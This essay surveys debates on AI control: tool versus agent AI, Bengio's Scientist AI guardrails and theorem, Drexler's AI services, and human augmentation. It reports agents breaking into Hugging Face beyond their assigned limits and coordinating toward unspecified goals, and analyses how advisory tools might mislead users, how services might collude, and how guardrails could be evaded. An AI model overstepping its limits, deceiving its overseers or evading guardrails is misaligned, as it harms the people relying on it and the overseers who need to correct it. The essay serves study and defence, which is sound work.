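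Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect the system to have the wrong aims from the start, whereas Aguirre argues that people would lose control of even a well-meaning system. Better alignment would therefore address their objection but not Aguirre's.

### AI as a technology people can govern

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that people must either align a superintelligence perfectly or lose to it. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over its surroundings. They argue that a system gets a consequential job only after it has performed reliably in less consequential ones. A machine that took orders as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at ordinary errands, so nobody would put it in charge of a factory. They accept that a system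 might deceive its testers, but consider this an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. They would rely on familiar safeguards, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and giving each system only the access it needs.

They also expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They want governments to use that time to make society better able to withstand failures.

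*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a simulation in which agents must pass through chokepoints, such as a mandatory authorisation, before they can take control of anything critical. These delays slow the most intelligent agents most. For example, suppose a slow agent needs 100 days to find a way to its goal and a fast one needs one day, but both must wait 30 days for an authorisation and can search while they wait. The slow agent still takes 100 days, but the fast one now takes 30, so it is about three times as fast instead of 100 times. The paper also argues that a new superintelligence would start with what people already know and could learn about the physical world only as fast as it could run experiments.

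The calculation depends on the fast agent waiting the 30 days, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not stay within OpenAI's limits. Nobody had given them that power after seeing a good record, which counts against the idea that AI systems gain power only as people give it to them. But the intrusion ended, OpenAI investigated it, and the lasting damage was small. Engineers have made other technologies safer by learning from accidents of that size.

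The two camps disagree about whether people will keep getting chances to learn from failures and fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect failures to show up while they are still small enough to fix, and safeguards to improve along with the systems. Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems to become capable enough to get past whatever is meant to stop them, after which nobody learns from the failure. People who accept the first view can treat overreach as a defect and work to make it less frequent. On the second view, a falling rate offers little reassurance, because a system able to defeat its overseers could also behave well until then.

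The agents of 2026 can't settle this question for either side, because people could still stop them. A better test would be to take safeguards that worked on one generation of models and try them, unchanged, on the next. If each generation needs much stronger safeguards than the last and developers are slow to supply them, that would support Aguirre's premise well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If old safeguards keep working, or improvements that take little effort are enough, the danger looks more like a property of particular designs than of delegation itself.

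## If the AI only advises and people act, is it safe?

Under Karnofsky's proposal, nobody would build a powerful agent, so people would not need to control one. They would ask an AI for plans, read them and carry out the ones they liked. A lot of software already works this way, and he argued that very capable AI could too.

### Why Karnofsky expected no tricks

Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the advice. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argues that the software has no overall quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver.

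By his definitions, a tool and an agent make the same calculation, but the agent then executes the best action while the tool explains it to a person. The tool is instructed to calculate and report, not to save the driver as many minutes as possible. A false report of a traffic jam might save time by pushing a driver onto a faster road, but the program can't select the lie for that effect because it doesn't predict how the driver will react to the screen.

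Karnofsky expected mistakes, since a tool could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He also thought that in most AI, calculating could be separated from executing. Intelligence seemed to him to involve listing and scoring actions before taking any, though he was not highly confident of this. For example, Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply display its top answers with a score for each.

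Karnofsky had answered three objections. The first was that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that scoring plans might require new data, and that collecting data is an action. He proposed that the tool explain what data it lacked and why, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once those had gone well. The third was that someone might build an agent anyway to gain power. Karnofsky thought the remedy was security measures, because someone that reckless would not apply a theory of safe agents.

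In a reply under the original critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), someone on the institute's side called the tool argument incorrect but conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to it. Yudkowsky answered it later that year.

### Choosing what goes in the report

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design. He found four parts of Karnofsky's short program that nobody had explained how to build. They would have to identify what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it. The explanation is harder than it may look. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Some process has to reduce that tree to a few lines, and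 the choice of lines determines what the reader knows.

In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If an AI has no information that music is valuable, it has no basis for mentioning the difference. It might also propose a plan to free up computer storage without mentioning that the plan would overwrite everyone's music. Reporting every consequence wouldn't help, because any action has too many for a person to read.

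A medical example shows how this could defeat the person's review. A violinist asks a tool which drug will prevent the most migraines. Drug A prevents eight a month but gives one patient in four a slight hand tremor. Drug B prevents seven and causes no tremor. The tool ranks drugs by migraines prevented, so it puts A first. If A also changes 10,000 measurable things about the body, reading about them all at ten seconds each would take her about 28 hours, so the tool shows her only ten effects, which could leave out the tremor.

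If the tool picks the ten largest changes, the list may include a harmless change in the colour of her urine but not the tremor. If it picks the ten most common, it will leave out a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. To include both the tremor and the fatal reaction, the tool has to rank effects by how much they matter to her, a judgment that Karnofsky's scheme was supposed to leave to the person.

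The score and the summary are also likely to omit the same things if the same designers chose what both cover. A search through thousands of drugs will tend to favour those whose drawbacks the score leaves out, and the summary won't mention those drawbacks either. The violinist would choose B if she knew about the tremor, but nothing she reads gives her a reason to ask about it.

Language models have weakened this objection since 2012. Developers could now have a model go through a list of predicted effects and pick out those a particular patient would care about, such as unsteady hands for a violinist. Testing also helps, because patients in a drug trial can report problems that nobody predicted. The objection still applies to effects that no model has predicted and to plans that people can carry out only once.

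### Reports chosen for their effect

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky with a more detailed procedure. The program would print its plan and answer questions about it by fixed methods, without choosing its wording to achieve a goal. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, carry them out by other means, and automate more only after many good results. Yudkowsky doubted that a machine with an alien way of planning could explain itself without working out which statements people would understand. If it does, it is choosing words for their effect on a reader, and the result depends on which effect its designers reward.

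He adapted an example from a reader's comment. Someone asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, and the tool reports that they will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Rewarding the tool for good outcomes instead of accurate reports would give it a reason to say false things whenever they led people to act in ways it scored as good.

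Karnofsky's reason for expecting no deceit therefore applies much better to Google Maps than to a chatbot. Google Maps displays routes in a fixed format. Training on human ratings adjusts a chatbot towards answers people like, so readers' reactions have shaped its answers even if it has never acted in the world.

A related problem arises if the tool predicts whether people will go through with a plan. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* points out that a plan to kill a list of named people one by one would score badly, because the tool's users would stop after the first few deaths. He concluded that a tool would propose only plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late.

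This depends on how the tool scores plans. One plan might save 1,000 lives if people finished it, but look so alarming that they would finish it only one time in 100. Another would save 100 lives, and people would always finish it. A tool that assumes people complete every plan ranks the first one higher, and its users almost always turn it down. A tool that allows for their reactions gives the first plan a score of 10 and the second a score of 100. Allowing for reactions favours plans people would approve of on reflection, but also plans that merely look acceptable. If a third plan would also save 1,000 lives and was just as alarming as the first, but hid its harm well, it would keep its full score of 1,000.

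Armstrong rated a superintelligent tool only slightly safer than a free agent. That seems too harsh for a tool that scores plans without predicting how its users will respond. But such a tool would keep offering plans that people reject, so its developers would be tempted to make it predict users' responses.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people could make complex software understandable. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't work the way its users think either, yet its display helps them understand its advice. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to explain any of its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out the reasons.

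Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI, but had changed his mind. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons. Deep learning had made him doubt that developers could usually see how a program reached its answers, and reinforcement learning seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove unworkable.

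### When the best plan is to build an agent

A tool AI can report its plan honestly and still recommend that people let it act on its own. Armstrong (2014) points out in *Tools want to become agents* that a good plan makes full use of its owner's resources. The AI is one of the most powerful of these, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to let the AI pursue it directly.

For example, a delivery company asks a tool how to reduce late deliveries. The best schedule needs 200 changes a day, and a dispatcher takes ten minutes to review each one, or more than 33 hours of review a day. A plan that lets the AI make the changes itself will therefore score higher than one that waits for the dispatcher. The plan might not make this handover explicit. Armstrong suggests that a plan could copy the AI's software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often that the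 tool is in effect running things.

In the comments, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong agreed that the tool would stop, but said the plan it had already suggested could still create an agent. The word "want" in his title is misleading, since the argument depends only on the tool searching for the most effective plan. An owner can refuse such a plan if it is stated openly, but many would accept it. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) observed that people were already turning text generators into agents as fast as they could because of the economic value.

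Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, goes further and argues that agents are only the means by which a more basic danger causes harm. In the essay's story, a researcher has a very capable text model with no desires, no memory between uses and no ability to plan more than a few seconds ahead. The researcher asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the researcher asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

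The model writes such a program because programs like that can get things done, which makes one a good answer to the question. It has no hidden motive. If the researcher runs the program, it might crash or order a ridiculous number of paperclips. In the worst case, copies of the model improve the program until it becomes a powerful agent. Veedrac then has the researcher ban such programs and ask only for advice on running a paperclip factory. The advice leads to self-replicating machines. The factory controls them, but they could kill everyone if someone sent them the wrong instructions. On this view, searching for extremely effective answers is dangerous whether an AI or a person carries them out.

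One objection is that the essay treats optimisation and agency as separate when they overlap. To achieve something difficult in a changing world, a system has to notice when things go wrong and try something else, which is much of what it means to be an agent. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of going as predicted. If nobody can revise the plan, it works only about 12% of the time. People following a tool's plan would have to keep coming back for new advice, and each time they would see what had happened so far and could stop. Taking away the agent therefore makes many extreme plans less likely to succeed.

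Extreme optimisation can also be harmless. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and finding the shortest solution endangers nobody, because it only tells someone how to turn the cube. Veedrac's argument is most convincing for answers that give people a dangerous new ability in a single step, such as the design of a weapon. Such answers can lead to harm without an AI agent, but someone still has to build and use what they describe. In the story, the researcher reads the program and doesn't run it, and Veedrac accepts that a model without goals would not try to persuade the researcher to run it.

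### Malicious users and powerful owners

Having a person read the AI's advice carefully doesn't prevent harm if that person wants to cause it. Karnofsky's tool accepts any parameter its user supplies, so it would rank ways to poison a reservoir just as it would rank ways to clean one. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky gave how to develop superweapons as an example of a question a programmer might ask such a system.

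A malicious user who gets only advice from an AI still needs materials, practical skill and often accomplices, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice. The AI's advice matters most where a lack of expertise was the main thing stopping the user. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous questions, but the system then has to predict how people will use its answers, and a patient user can split a project into questions that each look innocent. The remaining protection has to come from controls on who may use the most capable tools and who can buy dangerous materials.

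Good advice can also concentrate power without anyone breaking the law. Suppose two companies each start with £1 billion, and one grows its money by 10% a year because it has better advice, while the other manages 5%. After 20 years, the first has about £6.7 billion and the second about £2.7 billion. The gap would grow faster if the leader spent its gains on improving the tool and kept the best version to itself. A government could use the same advantage to outmanoeuvre its opponents.

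A powerful owner of AI tools still depends on other people more than an owner of AI agents does. A ruler with an excellent AI adviser needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders or warn the public, while capable agents might let the ruler replace them. The need for staff is a weak protection when they are loyal or well paid, and it does nothing to stop a company from growing rich through good decisions.

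### Good advice that makes everyone late

Harm can arise even if no tool misleads its user and every user means well. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described an example in 1968 that, like Karnofsky's route planner, involves choosing a driving route.

Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city, through either Ashford or Barton. The road from the suburb to Ashford and the road from Barton to the city are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The other two roads are wide and always take 45 minutes each. The drivers divide evenly between the two routes, so each driver spends 2,000/100 = 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65.

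Then a free shortcut that takes no time to drive opens from Ashford to Barton. A driver can now skip the wide roads and use both narrow ones, for a trip of about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. A route planner recommends this, which is the right advice for that driver. As others follow, the narrow roads fill up. In the table, drivers who don't use the shortcut are assumed to still divide evenly between the two old routes.

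| Drivers using the shortcut | Their journey (minutes) | Journey by an old route (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The shortcut is the faster choice in every row, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it. Each narrow road then takes 40 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 80. A driver who went back to an old route alone would take 85, so nobody gains by switching back. Every driver is following the best available advice, but they all arrive 15 minutes later than before the shortcut opened.

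A developer who tested the planner on 500 drivers would find that it saved each of them 20 minutes and slightly reduced the average journey time across all drivers. The harm appears only when many more people use it. If all 4,000 drivers relied on the planner, it could leave out the shortcut and restore the 65-minute journey. But it would not be showing users their fastest route, and any driver who found out could save 25 minutes by taking the shortcut. Closing the shortcut, or charging enough to use it, would restore the 65-minute journey without hiding anything from drivers.

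The numbers are chosen to produce the effect, and most useful roads don't make everyone late. But the same thing can happen wherever an option gets worse as more people take it. A careers tool might correctly tell each student that medicine pays well, then lead so many to choose it that they can't all find jobs.

### What the human step changes

If people carry out every action and the AI system has no way to act, it cannot cause harm through unapproved actions of its own. Without access to the company's database, the model at PocketOS could have suggested deleting it but could not have done so. Agents that could not run code could not have carried out the break-ins at Hugging Face. Limiting AI to advice would have prevented much of what went wrong with agents in 2026.

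Having people carry out the AI's advice reduces the danger of bad or extreme plans but doesn't eliminate it. This safeguard works best when a plan unfolds slowly and its early results show whether it is going wrong. It works badly when the AI's summary of the plan omits the harm, when a single irreversible action is enough to cause it, or when people trust the advice too much to check it. It also slows an AI's owner who wants to take power and needs other people's cooperation.

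Even if the AI only advises, a user can still use it to cause harm, and many sensible decisions can add up to a bad result. Checking the advice more carefully would not have helped the 4,000 drivers, because the shortcut was the fastest route for each of them.

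## Can a powerful AI be built without goals of its own?

Rewarding an AI adviser for how people react to it gives it an incentive to mislead them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes an AI that would predict events without a stake in them. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe LawZero's aim as a highly intelligent system that cannot hold or pursue goals of its own.

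Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, drop the goals and have very few affordances, because it could only return probabilities.

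On this account, a program that labels photos as cats or dogs based on the evidence has no goal, but it gains a preference if its developers artificially give cats double weight. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goal either, though it can imitate people who have goals. Developers usually add goals afterwards, by training the model to follow instructions and give answers that raters like.

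An AI that copied a real scientist would acquire human motives along with the knowledge. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* mentions J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had a reputation as a skilled manipulator. It compares the core of LawZero's system to a network of theories that people can question.

### Theories first, answers second

The 2025 design has two components. A world model proposes theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely a given answer is. Bengio and colleagues explain the split with the board game Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human partly by practising on games generated from the rules. A good world model could likewise generate practice questions for the inference machine, including rare and dangerous situations that rarely appear in real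 data.

Both components keep track of uncertainty. Two theories may explain the data equally well, and ordinary training can arbitrarily pick either one. If only one predicts that an action is harmful, picking the other would hide the danger. The world model therefore keeps every plausible theory and weights it by how well it explains the data and how short it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

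Given the data and the starting weights assigned to theories, each well-posed question has one correct probability, and more computing power should bring the estimate closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, and agents to become more dangerous. But the system could miss a good theory entirely, and they compare its search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. When they wrote, researchers had tried these search methods only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody had shown that the methods would work at the scale of the largest AI systems.

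### Separating a claim from its truth

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) describes the design mathematically. It sets out three stages: sorting the data, training a Predictor on them, and releasing the Predictor's answers through ordinary software.

The first stage records who said something separately from whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue a flat-earth website in much the same way as an astronomy textbook. Scientist AI would instead record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and computational results would enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else would enter as a named source's statement, with its date and place of publication.

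When a source claims x, the Predictor has to account for "x is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as the author's loyalties or ignorance. People could then ask whether x is true, not just what someone would probably write about it. Separating what people write from what is true is also supposed to stop the system from picking up human drives. A passage in which someone pleads for their life would be evidence about that person, and the Predictor would not be trained to continue the plea as its own.

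Suppose a violinist asks whether a migraine drug can cause a tremor. One in five similar drugs causes tremors. The manufacturer says in its leaflet that this one doesn't, but it would probably say that even if the drug did. A clinic with no financial interest in the drug then reports tremors among its patients.

| | Drug can cause a tremor | Drug cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 20% | 80% |
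| Chance that the leaflet would say "no tremor" | 90% | 99% |
| Probability after the leaflet | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Chance that the clinic would report tremors | 80% | 5% |
| Probability after the clinic's report | 78.4% | 21.6% |

Updating on the leaflet means multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of the leaflet's claim under that hypothesis, which gives 18% and 79.2%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. The leaflet hardly changes the starting probabilities, whereas the clinic's report changes them a great deal.

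Suppose that if the drug can cause a tremor, it does so in one patient in four. After the leaflet, a system that adopted the likelier hypothesis would tell the violinist she faced no risk. A system that averaged over both hypotheses would put her risk at 18.5% × 25%, or about 4.6%, and would raise it to about 20% after the clinic's report.

Bengio and colleagues want to do this for any statement that people can express in words, mathematics or code. No computer could do it exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. Its training score would be perfect only if every answer matched the posterior. They call a Predictor honest if it aims to match the posterior and ignores the effects its answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because its data are poor.

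For questions too hard for a quick estimate, a second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might matter, such as "the clinic's patients were also taking lithium". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages the answer over several sets of such statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. People can read these statements to see what the answer is based on. A misleading explanation should be hard to sustain because training penalises inconsistent probabilities. But a network may contain knowledge that never appears in these statements, a problem that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved.

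### Withholding a dangerous answer

The Predictor returns only probabilities. The scaffold decides what to ask it and what to release, and it includes a guardrail against harms that the designers have specified. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the Predictor how likely the harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer doesn't. If releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more, the system returns "no prediction". (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

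With a limit of 1 on the rise in log-odds, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, a log-odds rise of about 1.6. It would allow one that raised the chance from 50% to 52%, a log-odds rise of 0.08, although this answer adds five times as much expected harm. Designers would need a much stricter limit where harm is already likely. The rule also assumes that silence is safe, but silence would be unsafe for someone asking how to stop heavy bleeding. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

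A guardrail could also check an agent's proposed actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding software then allows the patch, asks for more checks or human approval, or falls back on something safer. *AI Safety* treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. A simple confirmation rule would have been enough at PocketOS, so a Predictor would be more useful against harmful actions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

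Some predictions change the thing they predict. Suppose depositors will withdraw their money if a forecaster puts a bank's chance of failure above 50%. The bank would then have a 90% chance of failing, compared with 5% if the forecast is lower. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so whoever chose between them would largely determine whether the bank fails. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes that choice and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. In the earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

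### Training with no stake in the result

Consequence-invariant training never updates the Predictor based on what its predictions cause once they are released. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but developers may not reward it, or prefer one version of it to another, because of what its answers cause.

Suppose two versions of a traffic forecaster do equally well on old records. After release, the first version's forecasts of heavy traffic keep drivers at home, so the roads become quieter and easier to predict. If the developers kept that version because its recent forecasts were more accurate, they would be rewarding it for changing the traffic. Bengio and colleagues' rule would require them to choose between the versions using only the old records. They could still add the new traffic data to a later training run as ordinary observations.

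Most chatbots would break this rule because developers train them on people's reactions to their answers. A company would also break it by dropping a version because customers disliked its answers. That makes the rule awkward for companies, which normally improve their products by finding out how customers respond to them.

Under the formal definition, training must proceed in the same way if possible futures are swapped for others that were equally likely at the start. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at random, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to treat −10 in the same way. The symmetry excludes many hidden targets, but the predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

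### Ten thousand matching mistakes

Even if training never rewards steering, it could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits how likely this is. It sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training scores, since two Predictors with the same score can make very different mistakes. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm above an acceptable level. The theorem states that

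chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C limits how many times larger training can make that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines once C is assumed to exist, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10 to the power −20,000. They expect C to be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training steers it towards dangerous Predictors.

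But mistakes often have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in 100 has never learned that encouraging emotional dependence is harmful. It would approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so R would be at least 1% if those Predictors had similar scores. Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect such a gap in understanding to clash with the Predictor's answers to related questions, and training would penalise that inconsistency. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it for any particular harm.

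Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many of them would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The safety case also assumes that a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe throughout its use. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a disaster starts with a one-in-a-million chance and each answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If the effects add up, the chance after 1,000 answers is about 2%, even though each answer's effect is far below a per-answer limit of 1.

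### What the theorem leaves out

The 2026 paper limits its scope to danger from the Predictor's own misalignment. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and misuse by people who ask an honest Predictor for help with something harmful. It lists what the first stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for sorting the world's text into facts and claims. It also leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to later work. Such an agent would be easy to build with a master program like the one Tallinn described in 2011.

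Leaving out honest mistakes is a serious problem for a guardrail. Suppose the Predictor honestly underestimates the danger of one harmful plan in 10,000. That error rate would be good if plans arrived at random, but an agent searching for a plan that the guardrail will approve could try 10,000 harmful ones, and on average one would get through. The argument about thousands of coordinated errors doesn't apply here, because the agent needs only one. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the Predictor is unsure, which would help with errors that the Predictor can recognise as likely.

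Designers also have to define harm. The paper concedes that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that an imperfect one is good enough for the guardrail, partly because the Predictor can consider several interpretations of it and allow for the more cautious ones.

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, says that LawZero plans to show its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would check the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini. In 2025, LawZero planned to make an early guardrail by retraining an existing language model, and to train a Predictor from scratch later. If it follows that plan, the theorem will not apply to its first guardrail, because the theorem assumes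 a Predictor that did not start as an ordinary language model. That guardrail could still provide the first evidence of whether the method makes a model more honest.

The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find harmful plans that the guardrail can't assess. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then ask donors, governments or AI companies to fund training at the scale of the most advanced systems. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing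 resources.

### Many services in place of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether very capable AI needs to be a single system. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One of the services is developing new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. Unlike Bengio, who wants one very general system without goals, Drexler would divide the work among many systems with small goals.

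Drexler argued that services could provide most of what people would want from a superintelligent agent. To automate medical research, for instance, researchers could use one service to find a molecule that blocks a particular protein and another to predict its side effects, then decide for themselves whether to test it. Neither service would need a concept of human welfare. He also thought that strong optimisation could keep a system narrow. Developers who select a translation system for accuracy and low use of computing power tend to eliminate versions that use it for anything else.

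The main objection is that several services can together act as an agent. Suppose a shop uses one service to forecast demand, another to plan campaigns, a third to write adverts and a fourth to buy advertising space. A short program runs all four every hour and repeats whatever sold most. Each service finishes its job in seconds, but the combined system chooses and carries out actions to raise sales for as long as the program runs.

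Drexler accepted that people could build agents out of services and that services would bring risks of their own, but he argued that people could get the benefits without building such agents. He also thought they could prevent services from colluding by training them differently and restricting what they communicate to one another. The shop's owner also benefits from having the goal written in a few lines of code, which anyone can read and change. But sales are still a proxy, and the objective may be bad even though people can read it.

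Some developments since 2019 fit Drexler's picture. Companies sell language models as services that answer one request at a time, and a model retains no information between requests unless the surrounding software supplies a record. Engineers also use AI to develop better AI. But Drexler expected a wide range of abilities to come from many specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and plan a holiday. Bengio and colleagues observed that by 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents.

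The break-in at Hugging Face happened partly because some agents abandoned the limited tasks that OpenAI had given them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes the agents in recent incidents as coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified. The Hugging Face agents were general-purpose, so the break-in doesn't refute Drexler's case for narrow services. But a small task does little to limit a general-purpose system, which can use all its other abilities to complete it.

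Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could collude too, and suggest using Scientist AI to check what such systems do. In the shop, a guardrail that checked each service separately would find a forecast, a plan, an advert and a purchase, each apparently harmless. If the program had learned to raise sales by showing gambling adverts to people with an addiction, the guardrail would have to examine who saw the adverts over several weeks to detect this.

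## What would AI that amplifies human thinking look like?

Intelligence augmentation starts with the person, whereas Bengio and Drexler both start with the machine and ask how to keep dangerous goals out of it. In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds learning what he wanted to know.

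If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider could have made six or seven times as many decisions in a day (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). He might also have chosen different problems, since by his own admission he chose them largely according to the clerical effort involved. He acknowledged that observing only himself gave him a very small sample.

In the partnership Licklider proposed, people set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that nobody planned for. The computer turns a hypothesis into a model, tests it against data and plots the outcome. Licklider contrasted this with systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, where people stayed on to do whatever the machine couldn't. He saw augmentation as a stage on the way to powerful AI, not as a substitute for it. He expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually, and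 wrote that the partnership might be useful for 15 years before then, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that a person's ability to solve complex problems comes from the combination of their artefacts (such as pens and computers), the language they think in, their methods, and their training. When someone gets a computer, the other three have to change too, and Engelbart wanted to study and improve all four together.

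To show how the parts affect one another, Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pencil-shaped reader that could copy any line of text the writer passed it over. At first this only saves retyping. But once rearranging text is easy, a writer can put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. This new way of composing makes more complicated arguments manageable. So nobody can judge such a tool on its own. A doctor who gets a faster way to search medical studies, but has never learned to ask which patients a study left out, may reach the wrong answer sooner.

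Engelbart also described an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer "clerk". When the architect checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. But the architect had to think of checking. The violinist whose drug caused a tremor had no reason to ask about one, so such a clerk would not have helped her.

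### Forty numbers for a typeface

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two uses of computers. In cognitive outsourcing, a person hands over a mental task and gets an answer back. In cognitive transformation, the person gains new concepts and operations to think with, as mathematicians did when Descartes showed how to express geometry in algebra.

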